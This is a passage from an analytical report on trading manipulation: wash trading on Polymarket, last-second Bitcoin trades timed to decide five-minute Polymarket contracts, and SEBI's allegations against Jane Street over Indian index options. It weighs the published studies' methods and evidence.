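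Any cut-off from 0.8 to 0.98 picks out A and B. They traded 105 shares in total, 10 of them with M, so the leak is 9.5%. The program flags the 95 shares they traded with each other, or 49% of the market. If A and B had each traded 10 shares with M and only 90 with each other, they would still score about 0.98, but the leak would be 20 out of 110, or 18%, and the program would flag nothing.

### A quarter of the shares

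The program flagged 24.2% of the 29 billion shares in the data. A fixed cut-off of 0.99 in every market would have flagged 18.0%, and 0.9 would have flagged 29.2%. About 14% of wallets did more than half their trading in flagged trades, but more than 90% of markets had no flagged trades.

The weekly figure began to climb in July 2024 and peaked at nearly 60% in December. It stayed high until late April 2025, fell below 5% for most of the summer, and rose back to about 20% in early October, just before the data end. Sports markets had the highest share over the whole period.

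| Category | Flagged over the whole period | Highest week |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 45% | 90% (October 2024) |
| Elections | 17% | 95% (March 2025) |
| Politics | 12% | 60% (December 2024) |
| Crypto | 3% | 21% (October 2025) |

These percentages are based on the number of shares traded, so a share that costs a tenth of a cent counts as much as one that costs 99 cents. The program flagged 98.5% of the 326.5 million shares traded in a contract on Nicolae Ciucă winning Romania's 2024 presidential election. That contract had the fifth-highest share volume on the exchange, but its shares cost only $2.6 million in total. Sirolly and colleagues also searched separately for four patterns, such as pairs of accounts that trade back and forth and long chains of resales. Trades matching those patterns made up about 14% of all shares but only 7% of all dollars, so wash trading probably accounts for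 well under a quarter of the money.

Trading volume is easy to misstate even without fraud. Schwartz (2024), *Election betting site Polymarket gives Trump a 67% chance of winning*, reports that the research firm Inca Digital put trading on the presidential market at about $1.75 billion, while Polymarket's site showed $2.7 billion. Another firm, Chaos Labs, said Polymarket was counting each share as a dollar. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* warns that the raw blockchain record also lists both sides of every match, so simply adding up the entries counts each trade twice.

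Chaos Labs estimated that about a third of the presidential market was wash trading. Sirolly and colleagues' program flagged no trades in the main Trump and Harris contracts because it found no cut-off there with a leak below 10%, as in the second version of the toy market. The lack of flagged trades therefore doesn't show that the trading was genuine.

### The clusters

Sirolly and colleagues describe 18 clusters of wallets, which they identified from money transfers, similar display names and repeated trades with known members. The clusters contain about 165,000 wallets, roughly one in eight of all that had ever traded on Polymarket.

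The clusters range from 40 to 109,142 wallets. The largest, labelled "Lander", traded 933 million shares. "TenChar", named after its members' random ten-character names, has 43,011 wallets and traded 188 million shares for only about $1 million.

Most clusters lost a little money, as one would expect of traders who have no information and occasionally trade against someone who does. The 200 MAY wallets traded 116.5 million shares and lost $57.86 in total. They belong to a network of 1,028 wallets that traded $407 million and lost $511. Polymarket charged no trading fees at the time. A 0.1% fee would have cost the network about $407,000.

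### No confirmed cases to test against

Nobody has a list of proven wash traders on Polymarket, so Sirolly and colleagues can't calculate how many of their flags are right. The best substitute is to look at transfers of USDC, a digital currency worth one dollar, because a direct transfer between two wallets is strong evidence of a common owner. In the network of 1,028 wallets, one called "fengchu" sent about $5,000 to each of six others within four hours, and researchers could trace the rest of the network's funding back to it. The scoring program uses no transfer data, yet it flagged 99.9% of the trading inside the network.

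That is good corroboration, but the network's 792 million shares are only about 11% of everything the program flagged. The other tests are weaker. Sirolly and colleagues chose two of the program's settings partly so that it would pick out obviously odd groups in a set of example markets, so its success with such groups is less impressive.

They also found clusters that the program mostly or completely missed. It flagged none of the trading by "monasa" and 1,815 related wallets. In one market, the central wallet kept at least 3,000 shares through hours of repeated trades and sold them only afterwards. Sirolly and colleagues mention keeping such a reserve as a way to evade the method. The program flagged only 8.7% of the trading in a cluster of 890 wallets, some of which held shares until settlement. The missed trading in both clusters would push the true figure above the estimate.

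Honest market-making programs could make the estimate too high. Sirolly and colleagues point out that high-scoring wallets close their positions much faster than low-scoring ones and at nearly the same price, although the scoring program uses neither time nor price. Among wallets that closed at least one position, 44% of the high scorers typically did so in under a minute, against 6% of the low scorers. This pattern rules out ordinary bettors, but market makers would show it too.

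The timing of the flagged trades is better evidence that the method does not mistake market makers for wash traders. Even with a fixed cut-off as low as 0.8, it finds essentially no wash trading before June 2024. If it confused the two, it should have flagged market makers then too. New trading programs might have arrived in the summer of 2024, but it is hard to see why nearly all the honest ones would have left the following spring and returned in October.

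The line between fake and honest trading isn't always clear. In a contract on the San Jose Sharks winning the Stanley Cup, 3,866 wallets bought at 99.6 cents and sold at 99.5, apparently mostly to create activity. They traded with 12 apparently genuine market makers, who needed no arrangement with them. The program generally doesn't count such trades as wash trading, though few people would call them real bets.

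Simpler tests flag different accounts. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* discards purchases by buyers whose trading is too concentrated among a few counterparties. It squares each counterparty's share of a buyer's trading, adds up the squares and excludes buyers who score 0.5 or above. Account A in the toy market would score 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and the test would rightly exclude it. But the test would also exclude C, an honest bettor who happened to buy only from M and would score 1. It would miss a wash trader who spread the same trades over a thousand wallets, because that trader would score close to 0.

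*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) reports much less wash trading, a median of 0.97% per market across 600 markets. It counts only trades that a wallet makes with itself, which Polymarket has blocked since 2023, and trades that a pair of wallets quickly reverses. The study presents its figure as a lower bound. The two results are also compatible because Sirolly and colleagues estimate that the median market has no wash trading. Most of it occurs in a small number of markets, which have little effect on a median.

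### Why anyone would do it

Sirolly and colleagues suspect that many of the traders hoped for an airdrop, in which a cryptocurrency company gives new tokens to its most active users. Traders who expect the company to count shares can look active efficiently by trading cheap ones. Sirolly says in *Polymarket volume inflated by ‘artificial’ activity, study finds* (Beyoud, 2025) that peaks in authentic trading follow news about the events, while peaks in wash trading are more likely to follow rumours about a token.

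The dates only loosely fit the idea that traders were hoping for a token. The first rise began in July 2024, two months before The Information reported that Polymarket was considering one, and the October 2025 rise came before the company confirmed its plans later that month. Rumours could have circulated earlier in both cases. A wish to push a contract up the home page would also explain high volume. The study doesn't suggest that Polymarket itself was responsible.

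Polymarket told Beyoud that it had no immediate comment and was reviewing the study. A year earlier, when Schwartz reported the Chaos Labs and Inca Digital findings, a Polymarket spokesperson said that the terms of use prohibit market manipulation and that "our transparency allows the market to decide". The summer lull might mean that the company had acted against wash trading or that wash traders had changed their habits in ways the program can't detect. Sirolly and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

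The Rutgers statistician Harry Crane, one of the critics TokenPost names, argues that claims of manipulation are exaggerated or politically driven. The charge of exaggeration is fair against anyone who cites the 25% figure to show that Polymarket's prices were rigged. In many of the study's examples, volume jumps while the price hardly moves, and the program flagged nothing in the main presidential contracts. The charge is weaker against the claim that the volume figures were inflated. The scores depend only on who traded with whom and whether they closed their positions, not on politics, and sport has the most flagged trading of any category.

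### Software, and no sign of AI

Sirolly and colleagues say only that people can make such trades by hand or through Polymarket's programming interface. Some of the clusters could hardly have been run by hand. Monasa's 1,811 trading partners all opened their accounts within an 18-minute span, an average of one every 0.6 seconds. In another market, 16 wallets resold the same 95 shares in a chain of 985 trades, about one a minute for 17 hours. The evidence is less clear for the MAY wallets, which made one trade every 20 seconds, a pace two people could manage by hand.

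None of this requires AI, since a short script with fixed rules can open accounts, generate names from random letters and pass shares from one wallet to the next. The detection method repeats a weighted average and isn't trained on labelled examples, so it isn't AI in the usual sense either. The study used a language model, ChatGPT 4o-mini, only to sort events into categories such as sport and politics. Any mistakes it made would affect the comparison between categories but not the overall 24.2%.

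### What the blockchain shows, and what Kalshi keeps private

The method requires data on which accounts were on each side of every trade and whether each was buying or selling. Polymarket's blockchain record gives both. The platform's public feed is a poor substitute because it often gets the direction wrong, according to *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026). *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* inferred the direction from changes in the list of open offers and was wrong about two times in five. With errors like that, an account closing its position would often appear to be adding to it.

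The blockchain record is also incomplete. Polymarket matches orders on its own computers and records only finished trades, so outsiders can't see whether two matching orders arrived together.

Nobody outside Kalshi can run the method on its trades, because its public records don't identify accounts. Customers may have a motive to wash trade, since Kalshi began rewarding trading volume in September 2025, though only for trades between 3 and 97 cents, which excludes the cheapest shares. Kalshi's identity checks make it harder for one person to open thousands of accounts. The company could run the method on its own records and count how many flagged pairs had the same owner. That would give the method's first measured error rate, although two customers who had agreed to trade with each other would still be counted as a false positive.

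## Bitcoin trades timed to decide five-minute contracts

The wash traders on Polymarket inflated its volume but seldom moved its prices. On the site's five-minute Bitcoin contracts, some traders appear to have changed who won. Unlike election contracts, these depend on a price that anyone with enough money can move for a few seconds, which was long enough to change the outcome.

The contracts are bets on whether Bitcoin's price will rise or fall over the next five minutes. They were a new trend in March 2026 (Garcia, 2026: *Betting on 5-minute swings on Bitcoin price are the hot new thing*). By late October, Polymarket's volume in short bets of this kind had reached $11 billion (Roberts, 2026: *Polymarket launches 15-minute 'Up or Down' contracts for the price of gold*).

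*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) compares records from Polymarket, where people held the bets, with records from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, where people traded Bitcoin. Neither market's records alone would have shown the scheme. The researchers, from Stanford and Singapore Management University, first posted the study on 30 June 2026 and revised it in November.

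### How a contract settles

A new contract opens every five minutes around the clock, or 288 a day. An Up share pays one dollar if Bitcoin's price at the close is at or above its price at the open, known as the strike. Otherwise, a Down share pays one dollar.

Both prices come from Chainlink, an oracle, or service that feeds outside data to programs on a blockchain. Several data firms each average the Bitcoin price across many exchanges, giving more weight to larger trades. Independent operators each take the median of those averages, and the network publishes the median of the operators' values.

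Chainlink's price draws on many exchanges, but a trader can move it mostly by trading on Binance, because arbitrageurs carry a jump there over to the other exchanges. Dai and colleagues found that Binance's price sat a steady 2.5 basis points (hundredths of a percent) above Chainlink's and finished on the same side of the strike as the official result in 85% of five-minute contracts. When Bitcoin had barely moved, Binance's price matched the official result only 61% of the time, so a trader who wanted to decide a contract had to push Binance's price clearly past the strike.

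Until 6 August 2026, Polymarket took one reading of the Bitcoin price at the open and one at the close, so a price that lasted for an instant could settle a contract. A small distortion could be enough, because half of all five-minute windows ended within 6.6 basis points of where they began.

### When a push pays

A trader who holds N Up shares gains from pushing up the price of Bitcoin if

N × (increase in the chance of winning) > cost of the push.

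Suppose a trader holds 10,000 shares that each pay $1 if she wins, and buying $1 million of Bitcoin in the last seconds would raise her chance of winning from 50% to 75%. The purchase would add $2,500 to her expected payout. If she loses 0.05% when she sells the Bitcoin, it would cost her $500. The price she paid for the shares doesn't matter because that money is already spent.

A trader who uses Bitcoin trades to decide a Polymarket contract only has to outweigh the last few seconds of Binance trading. The scheme can therefore be worthwhile even though Polymarket is much smaller, with about 105,000 shares changing hands in the median contract while $3.15 million of Bitcoin traded on Binance. Praveen Kumar and Duane Seppi analysed the general scheme for futures in 1992, and India's market regulator has made a related allegation about index options.

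### Why ordinary buyers pay

Dai and colleagues' model has one contract and two chances to trade Bitcoin, one early and one late. Some Bitcoin orders come from a trader who knows what Bitcoin is worth, and the rest come from people who buy or sell at random. The Bitcoin dealer can't tell the two kinds of order apart, so it raises its price after a buy and lowers it after a sell.

Sometimes a manipulator who knows nothing about Bitcoin's value has bought Up shares beforehand. If the early order is a buy, her side is already winning and she does nothing. If it is a sell, she buys Bitcoin late to bring the price back up.

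The dealer knows this can happen, so after somebody buys Up shares, it treats a late purchase of Bitcoin as a possible push and raises the Bitcoin price by less than it otherwise would. This restrains the manipulator, who stays away most of the time because each push would achieve less if pushes were frequent. It also hurts ordinary buyers of Up shares, because a genuine late purchase now raises the price less too.

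In the study's worked example, 30% of ordinary Bitcoin orders are informed, and the formulas have the manipulator buying the contract only 4% of the time. An ordinary buyer of one Up share then faces these possibilities:

| Early and late Bitcoin orders | Chance | Share's value, no manipulator | Share's value, possible manipulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy, buy | 27% | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Buy, sell | 23% | $0.50 | $0.50 |
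| Sell, buy | 23% | $0.50 | $0.37 |
| Sell, sell | 27% | $0 | $0 |
| Average | | $0.50 | $0.47 |

The share still costs 50 cents, so the buyer loses about three cents on average, even when no manipulator is present. I estimate from the formulas that about 73% of the buyers' losses go to Polymarket's market maker, 20% cover the cost of the pushes and 7% become the manipulator's profit.

The real division was very different, with Polymarket's market makers losing money in the contracts with the largest late bursts (see the profit figures below). The model also assumes that the Bitcoin dealer sees every order for the contract, though not who placed it, and adjusts its prices in response. That is doubtful when about 1,700 wallets trade a typical five-minute contract. Ordinary traders can lose in a simpler way that doesn't require such a dealer, by holding the side that the push defeats.

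### The last ten seconds

Polymarket began listing fifteen-minute and four-hour Bitcoin contracts in October 2025, and its five-minute contract began trading on 12 February 2026. Dai and colleagues compared trading on Binance in the 100 days before any of these contracts existed with trading there in the first 56 days of the five-minute contract. They divided each five-minute window into thirty ten-second slices and measured the order flow in each, ignoring its direction.

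Before the contracts launched, the last ten-second slice looked like the others. After the launch, its order flow rose by about 50% relative to the earlier slices. Its typical price move rose by 15%, and the amount of Bitcoin on offer near the current price rose by 5%.

Something else might have changed on Binance between the two periods, so the researchers also compared contracts within the later period. In about 6% of them, an Up share cost between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the close, so a small push to Bitcoin's price could decide the result. The late jump in order flow was 3.9 times as large in these contracts as in the rest. Bitcoin news should not arrive more often when a Polymarket contract is almost evenly priced, so it is unlikely to explain the difference.

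The dealers' behaviour also fits traders pushing the price better than it fits traders reacting to news. Dealers offer less when they fear that buyers know something they don't, but Binance's dealers offered 19% more Bitcoin at the end of near-even contracts than at the end of others. Polymarket's market makers, who would lose money if a push succeeded, offered 64% less.

### Prices that go back

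Price rises caused by real news tend to last, while those caused by a buyer who has no information and only wants a higher price for a moment tend to reverse once the buying stops. Reversal is therefore a useful test for uninformed buying. Dai and colleagues tested for it by comparing the price move in the last ten seconds of each contract with the move in the ten seconds after it closed.

On average, about a tenth of the late move reversed, but in near-even contracts about a quarter did. If late moves are a mixture of news, which lasts, and pushes, which reverse completely within ten seconds, the fraction that reverses equals the pushes' share of the variance in late moves, or about a quarter in near-even contracts. If pushes reverse only by half in that time, their share is twice as large.

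The figure of a tenth is weaker evidence than it looks because something other than these bets probably caused part of the change. The same measure had already shifted towards reversal between October and February, by about three quarters as much, at five-minute marks when no Polymarket contract was settling. The difference between near-even contracts and the rest doesn't have this problem because both groups come from the same weeks.

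A price reversal can't be used to tell why someone traded, though. A fund that quickly sells a large holding also moves the price temporarily, and so does a dealer who buys Bitcoin to hedge and sells it a moment later.

### Near-certain bets that lost

Dai and colleagues looked for the contracts most likely to contain a push by dividing the order flow in the last ten seconds by the typical flow in earlier slices of the same contract. They flagged the top tenth, 1,613 contracts, where the last slice had at least 16 times the typical flow. Flow in the last slice of these contracts averaged $1.7 million, compared with $18,000 in an ordinary slice.

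Of the flagged contracts, 56% were overnight and 44% were at weekends, compared with 40% and 27% of the others. Attempts to push the price have more effect when few people are trading. But part of the pattern comes from the arithmetic, because the ratio divides by order flow, which is small at night.

In about half of the flagged contracts, the burst went against the side that Polymarket's traders favoured. The underdog won far more often than usual in those contracts.

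| Favourite's price ten seconds before the close | Underdog wins, ordinary contracts | Underdog wins, burst in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 41% | 65% |
| 60–70 cents | 29% | 68% |
| 70–80 cents | 18% | 54% |
| 80–90 cents | 9% | 54% |
| 90 cents or more | 1% | 34% |

The last row covers 304 flagged contracts, so about 104 near-certain bets lost in 56 days, or roughly two a day. Anyone who bought those underdogs at under ten cents would have made several times their money.

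These win rates show that the bursts were large enough to decide contracts, but not why people placed the orders. Any large sale of Bitcoin against the favourite would help the underdog, whether the seller wanted to win a bet or had just read bad news. The comparison with near-even contracts and the reversals are better evidence of motive.

### Could it have been hedging?

The strongest innocent explanation is that market makers were hedging. A market maker who has sold many Up shares loses money if Bitcoin rises, so it may buy Bitcoin to offset the loss. That purchase could push the price over the strike even if nobody intended it. Hedging would also be heaviest in near-even contracts, and the price would fall back when the market maker sold the Bitcoin, so neither finding helps rule it out.

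Dai and colleagues argue that a market maker has almost nothing to hedge when one side is nearly certain to win, yet bursts overturned those contracts too. The argument holds well for shares priced at 99 cents but less well for those at 90. With ten seconds left and a typical Bitcoin move of two basis points, a standard bell-curve calculation shows that an even-odds share changes in value by about 20 cents for each basis point Bitcoin moves. A share at 90 cents still changes by about nine cents, and one at 99 cents by little more than one cent.

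They also point out that the market makers together were short only about 1,350 Up shares in flagged contracts with an upward burst. The market makers could lose at most about $1,350, and it would be odd to protect that with $1.7 million of Bitcoin. But at even odds, that short position would lose about $270 for each basis point that Bitcoin rose, so a textbook hedge would need about $2.7 million of Bitcoin. Size alone therefore doesn't rule out hedging, although few sensible firms would pay the costs of trading millions to avoid such a small loss.

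The timing is more convincing. A hedger buys as the risk builds up and, by the same calculation, would need roughly $700,000 of Bitcoin with 85 seconds left if the contract were still even. Binance's cumulative order flow was close to zero by then. Nearly all the buying came in the last ten seconds, which fits a trader who cares about the closing price much better than one who has been exposed to risk for minutes.

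### Settling on an average

Polymarket announced on 30 July 2026 that it would stop settling these contracts on single readings. From 7 August it used an average of Chainlink's price over the last 30 seconds, and from 14 August over the last 60. A push now moves the settlement price by

size of the push × (seconds it lasts / 60).

If a trader raises Bitcoin's price by three basis points for the last ten seconds, the one-minute average rises by only half a basis point, a sixth of the former effect. To get the full effect, she would have to hold the price up for the whole minute while other traders sold to her. Most of the average is already fixed by the last ten seconds, and the share of contracts still near even at that point fell from 4.0% to 0.4%.

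Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the change with 79 days from 14 August. The late jump in order flow on Binance fell from 30% above its pre-launch level to 13% above, and the late price moves returned to normal. Near-even contracts no longer had a larger jump than the rest. Before the change, bursts against a favourite priced at 90 cents or more overturned 27% of contracts. Afterwards they overturned 2.5%, compared with 2.0% of ordinary contracts that were overturned.

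They also looked for traders who had adapted by spreading their purchases over the minute. Order flow rose slightly in some of the earlier slices, but no more in near-even contracts than in others. Contracts with unusually heavy flow over the whole minute had more upsets, which any real price move would also cause, but winners took no more money from losers in those contracts than in others.

Polymarket announced the rule change two weeks after Bloomberg reported the study, so publicity may have deterred some traders. The average amount bet per contract also fell, from $35,600 to $22,600, which left less to win. The change does show that the late bursts depended on the settlement rule, but not whether they came from hedging or from pushing the price, because averaging reduces both the need for late hedging and the reward for pushing.

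Comparing the periods before and after the change also gives a rough idea of how many flagged contracts involved no manipulation. In the 79 days before the change, 10.3% of contracts crossed the threshold of 16 times the typical flow. Afterwards, 6.2% still did, though pushing the price was no longer profitable. If those later bursts had ordinary causes, and such bursts were equally common earlier, about six in ten of the contracts flagged before the change would have crossed the threshold without a push.

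Dai and colleagues do not report any explanation from Polymarket for the change or any regulatory action over the trades. US law requires exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". The CFTC repeated that requirement for event contracts in March 2026, before the study appeared.

### Who made the money

In July, the cryptocurrency news site Unchained reported that a small group of traders may have taken $8.2 million out of these contracts. The figure comes from Polymarket's public wallet records. Dai and colleagues labelled a wallet a manipulator if it had traded in at least five flagged contracts and made at least $2,000 from them in total. They found 821 such wallets among about 243,000.

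| Group | Wallets | Profit in 1,613 flagged contracts | Profit in 14,460 other contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled manipulators | 821 | $8.2 million | $0.1 million |
| Market makers | 227 | −$0.6 million | $3.1 million |
| Everyone else | 242,107 | −$7.6 million | −$3.2 million |

The label's weakness is that it depends on profit. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe intent and that a trader could qualify through luck or unrelated information. The group was chosen for its winnings, like the Orcas in military markets, so it is bound to show a profit. Everyone else together must then show a loss, because one trader's gain is another's loss.

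The 821 wallets roughly broke even in the other contracts, so they were not simply better traders, but they could have been lucky, because lucky winners also break even elsewhere. Twenty combinations of the two cut-offs gave gains of between $4.1 million and $10.0 million, but every combination selects winners, so these results don't rule out luck either.

In the later data, the same rule picked out 921 wallets that gained $7.4 million in flagged contracts in the 79 days before the settlement change. In the 79 days after it, those wallets made $8,000. This drop doesn't settle the matter, because a group of lucky winners would also have stopped winning in the next period, even without the change. A better test would check whether the 821 wallets from the spring kept winning in early summer, while single readings still decided the contracts. Dai and colleagues don't report how many of the 821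 were among the 921.

In another check, they applied the same profit rule after the change, to the tenth of contracts with the heaviest flow over the final minute. The rule picked out only 184 wallets, with $1.1 million in gains. Adjusted for the smaller amounts bet, that would be about $1.8 million, or a quarter of the $7.4 million. By this rough estimate, luck and ordinary skill could explain a substantial part of the money, but probably not most of it.

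The $8.2 million also excludes the cost of the pushes and Polymarket's fees. It averages about $5,100 per flagged contract, while the average burst was $1.7 million, so the gain would disappear if buying and reselling the Bitcoin cost 0.30% of the amount traded. Traders who pay low fees on Binance could have kept much of the gain, and others could have lost money on every push.

Nobody has publicly connected the wallets to the Binance accounts that placed the late orders. Some of the 821 wallets may belong to people who noticed the pattern and bet on it without buying Bitcoin. Binance's customer records could distinguish them from the traders who placed the orders, much as bank records distinguished fixers from lucky gamblers in baseball.

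The study doesn't show whether the wallets worked together or whether software ran them. Dai and colleagues treat each wallet as a separate trader, though they say one person may own several. Bursts of trading at precise times, often at night and at weekends, suggest automation, but the 921 wallets averaged about 20 contracts a day, which a person could manage by hand. There is no evidence that AI was involved, and a program wouldn't need AI to buy Bitcoin at a set second.

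### Fifteen minutes instead of five

A longer contract gives Bitcoin's price more time to move away from the strike, so a push of a given size is less likely to change the result. In the model, with 30% of orders informed, the chance that a late push can still change the result is 46% after two ordinary rounds of trading, 15% after ten and 3.5% after thirty.

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Polymarket had a fifteen-minute contract that used the same Chainlink readings, but no five-minute contract yet. Dai and colleagues compared the fifteen-minute contract's settlement times with the other five-minute marks. They then subtracted the same difference measured before that contract existed, because trading programs may favour quarter hours anyway. Late order flow rose by about 7%, compared with 50% for the five-minute contract, and they found no reversal caused by the settlement.

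Contract length probably doesn't explain all of that gap. In a spring 2026 sample, a fifth of five-minute windows ended within 1.8 basis points of where they began. Typical moves over fifteen minutes were nearly twice as large, so about one fifteen-minute window in nine should have ended that close. A push could then decide the contract about half as often, yet the jump in order flow was only a seventh as large. Traders may also have needed time to discover the tactic.

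The results from after February support that suspicion. Dai and colleagues looked at 132 closes where the fifteen-minute contract was near even but the five-minute contract ending at the same moment was not. The late jump in order flow was about three times as large as at closes where neither was near even, and more of the price move reversed. They attribute this to the larger combined payoff when two contracts settle together. The result also suggests that fifteen-minute contracts were worth trying to influence once people had learned how, which makes a longer contract less reliable protection than averaging.

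That matters because the format is spreading. Kalshi listed fifteen-minute contracts on gold and silver in August 2026, and Roberts reports that Polymarket followed with gold in October, again using Chainlink's data. Some established exchanges already avoid settling on a single price reading. CME Group, the large US futures exchange, settles its hourly event contracts on an average over the last 30 or 60 seconds. Nasdaq's new yes-or-no options on its main share index settle on prices from the closing auction, which combines orders from many traders, so a manipulator would have to outweigh all their orders at once.

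## Index options in India and the Jane Street dispute

Options on India's share indices already settle on an average taken over the final half hour of trading, a much longer period than the one Polymarket adopted to stop last-second pushes in Bitcoin. India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), nevertheless alleges that the American trading firm Jane Street moved an index of bank shares to profit from options on it.

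On 3 July 2025 SEBI barred four Jane Street companies from the Indian market and ordered them to deposit 48.4 billion rupees, or $570 million (Fortune, 2025). SEBI issued the order before hearing the firm's side (National Stock Exchange of India, *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street*, 2025). Its investigation is still open. Jane Street denies any manipulation and has appealed.

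Software placed the trades, but nobody alleges any misuse of AI. SEBI counts Jane Street among the 2.5% of foreign investors in India that trade by algorithm, and the lawyer Vishrut Kansal treats the case as algorithmic manipulation in *Jane Street and the Expiry Day Trap* (2025).

### What the positions were worth

An index option pays according to the level of a share index on a fixed day, called its expiry. A call with a strike of 47,000 pays the amount by which the index finishes above 47,000, and a put with the same strike pays the amount by which it finishes below. Most of this case concerns Bank Nifty, an index of 12 Indian bank shares.

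A small payment for an option buys a large bet, so the price of an option says little about how much its owner stands to gain. SEBI therefore uses cash-equivalent exposure, the value of shares that would gain or lose the same amount if the index moved slightly:

exposure = number of options × index level × delta.

In the first eight minutes of trading on 17 January 2024, Jane Street sold about 740,000 more calls with a strike of 47,200 than it bought. SEBI counts this as a bearish exposure of 14.7 billion rupees, although the calls sold for only about 0.2 billion. The exposure figure implies a delta of about 0.42, meaning that each call's price would change by about 0.42 rupees if the index moved by one point.

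Measured this way, trading in Bank Nifty options that day was 353 times as large as trading in the 12 shares. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, and most of them used the index to judge what an option was worth. SEBI's theory is that a firm with enough money could move prices in the small share market and profit in the much larger options market.

### One expiry day

Bank Nifty opened 3.2% down on 17 January 2024, after HDFC Bank, India's largest private bank, published disappointing results. Bank Nifty options expired that afternoon. SEBI chose this day as its main example because it was Jane Street's most profitable in those options.

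| | 9:15 to 11:47 | 11:49 to 15:30 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank shares and their futures | Bought 43.7 billion rupees | Sold 53.7 billion rupees |
| Bearish exposure through expiring options | Rose from 73 billion to 394 billion | Peaked at 466 billion at 13:53, then shrank |

Jane Street lost 0.62 billion rupees buying and selling shares and futures that day and made 7.35 billion on Bank Nifty options. A future is a contract to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now.

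Such a loss could be worth taking because each 1% fall in the index brought a gain of about 3.9 billion on the bearish exposure of 394 billion, but a loss of only about 0.44 billion on the 43.7 billion held in shares and futures. SEBI says that the morning purchases propped up the index while Jane Street sold calls and bought puts at favourable prices, and that the afternoon sales then pushed it down.

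### How SEBI built the case

SEBI's investigation began with news reports in April 2024 about a lawsuit over a secret Jane Street strategy in Indian options. Foreign funds in India may not buy and sell the same shares within a day, so an Indian subsidiary traded the shares while foreign affiliates took large positions in futures and options. SEBI treated the four Jane Street companies as one trader because they had common ownership and Jane Street's email domain appeared on their account documents. Without evidence linking the companies, the pattern across shares and derivatives would have been harder to see.

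SEBI ranked the days from January 2023 to March 2025 by Jane Street's profit in Bank Nifty options, took the top 30, and narrowed them to 18 expiry days. It found the morning-and-afternoon pattern on 15 of these days and a burst of trading near the close on the other three. It later added three days from May 2025 involving options on Nifty, the main index of 50 large companies.

SEBI says that profits alone prove nothing and that it used them only to choose which days to examine. But a sample of the most profitable days cannot show what Jane Street did on the others. If pushing the index with share trades worked, the firm should have earned more on days when it did so than on days when it held similar options but did not trade the shares. SEBI has not published that comparison.

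For a related reason, profit by market is weak evidence of manipulation. A hedged trader expects to lose on one side. For example, someone who buys a share at 100 and sells a future on it at 101 loses five on the share if both end at 95, but gains six on the future. SEBI quotes India's Supreme Court, "Nobody intentionally trades for loss." Over the whole period Jane Street made 433 billion rupees on index options and lost 72 billion on single-share futures.

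Jane Street's share of trading is harder to explain away. On the January morning, it accounted for 15–25% of all trading in nearly every bank share and future it bought. The next largest net buyer of the shares bought 10.4 billion rupees' worth, compared with Jane Street's 18.5 billion. In the futures, the next largest net buyer bought 1.6 billion rupees' worth, compared with Jane Street's 25.2 billion.

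### Measuring the push

SEBI also tried to measure how far these trades moved prices. It compared the price of each Jane Street trade with the price of the trade just before it, by any trader, and added up the differences. By this measure, Jane Street's purchases raised ICICI Bank's share price by 1,652.85 rupees during the morning, and everyone else's trades lowered it by 1,659.30. The share cost about 990 rupees, and its price fell by 6.45 that morning.

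Those figures are so large because the method counts the same small step many times. Suppose buyers pay 100.05 for a share and sellers receive 100.00. One trader buys 1,000 times, and after each purchase somebody else sells. The method assigns +50 to the buyer and −50 to everyone else, though the price ends where it started. The two scores must add up to the overall price change, so the negative score doesn't show that the rest of the market was bearish. The method shows that Jane Street often paid the asking price instead of waiting, which an arbitrageur in a hurry would also do.

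SEBI's test of orders has another weakness, because it includes only orders that led to trades. It leaves out any buy orders that waited below the market price and were never filled, which would have counted in Jane Street's favour.

A rule of thumb gives a more believable size for the push. Traders often estimate the effect of a large order as a normal day's price move times the square root of the order's share of that day's trading. Jane Street's morning purchases were about 6% of the day's trading in the bank shares and their futures. If Bank Nifty moves 1% on a normal day, the purchases would have raised it by about 0.24%, or 115 points. A push of that size up and another down might have been worth one to two billion rupees on the options. The round trip cost 0.62 billion, so the alleged scheme could have been profitable. But SEBI counts 7.35 billion as illegal gain for the day, and most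 of that would then have come from a fall that bad news about HDFC Bank may explain.

### Was there anything to arbitrage?

Jane Street told its employees in July 2025 that the trading was ordinary index arbitrage. SEBI's figures allow a partial check of that claim.

Selling a call and buying a put with the same strike has the same payoff as selling the index itself. The price at which a trader sells it this way is

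strike + price of the call − price of the put.

If that sum is above the actual index, an arbitrageur can sell through the options, buy the shares and keep the difference. SEBI printed the prices of ten pairs of options for the first eight minutes of 17 January. The pair with a strike of 47,000 gives these levels:

| End of minute | Bank Nifty | Level implied by the options | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
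| 9:15 | 46,814 | 47,335 | 521 |
| 9:16 | 46,879 | 47,180 | 300 |
| 9:18 | 47,060 | 47,178 | 118 |
| 9:20 | 47,144 | 47,237 | 93 |
| 9:22 | 47,177 | 47,187 | 10 |

At 9:15 the index levels implied by all ten call-put pairs were within eight points of each other, so a single stale price cannot explain the gap between options and shares. The options implied an index about 1.1% higher than share prices did, and the textbook response was to buy shares, sell calls and buy puts. The gap closed mainly because the index rose. Over the same minutes the price of the 47,000 call fell from 480 rupees to 308, which fits poorly with the claim that Jane Street's buying inflated call prices. SEBI could reply that the call would have fallen further if the index had stayed low.

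Arbitrage explains much less of what followed. An arbitrageur matches the two sides, but by 9:22 Jane Street had added 87.5 billion rupees of bearish exposure through options and made only 5.7 billion of purchases in the six largest banks. By 11:47 those totals had reached 321 billion and 43.7 billion. The difference, about 277 billion, was a bet that the index would fall. Such a bet is lawful, and selling overpriced options without buying the matching shares is a reasonable way to make it. But Jane Street added nearly three quarters of the exposure after the price gap had almost closed, and the published prices do not show whether it reopened.

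In August 2024, the firm also told SEBI that the trades served to "remove unwanted delta". This is consistent with the morning trades, because buying shares reduces a bearish exposure. But between 11:47 and 13:53, the exposure grew from 394 billion to 466 billion while Jane Street sold the shares that offset it, which a firm that wanted less exposure would have kept. However, these figures cover only options that expired that day, and positions in other contracts might account for the sales.

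### The last half hour

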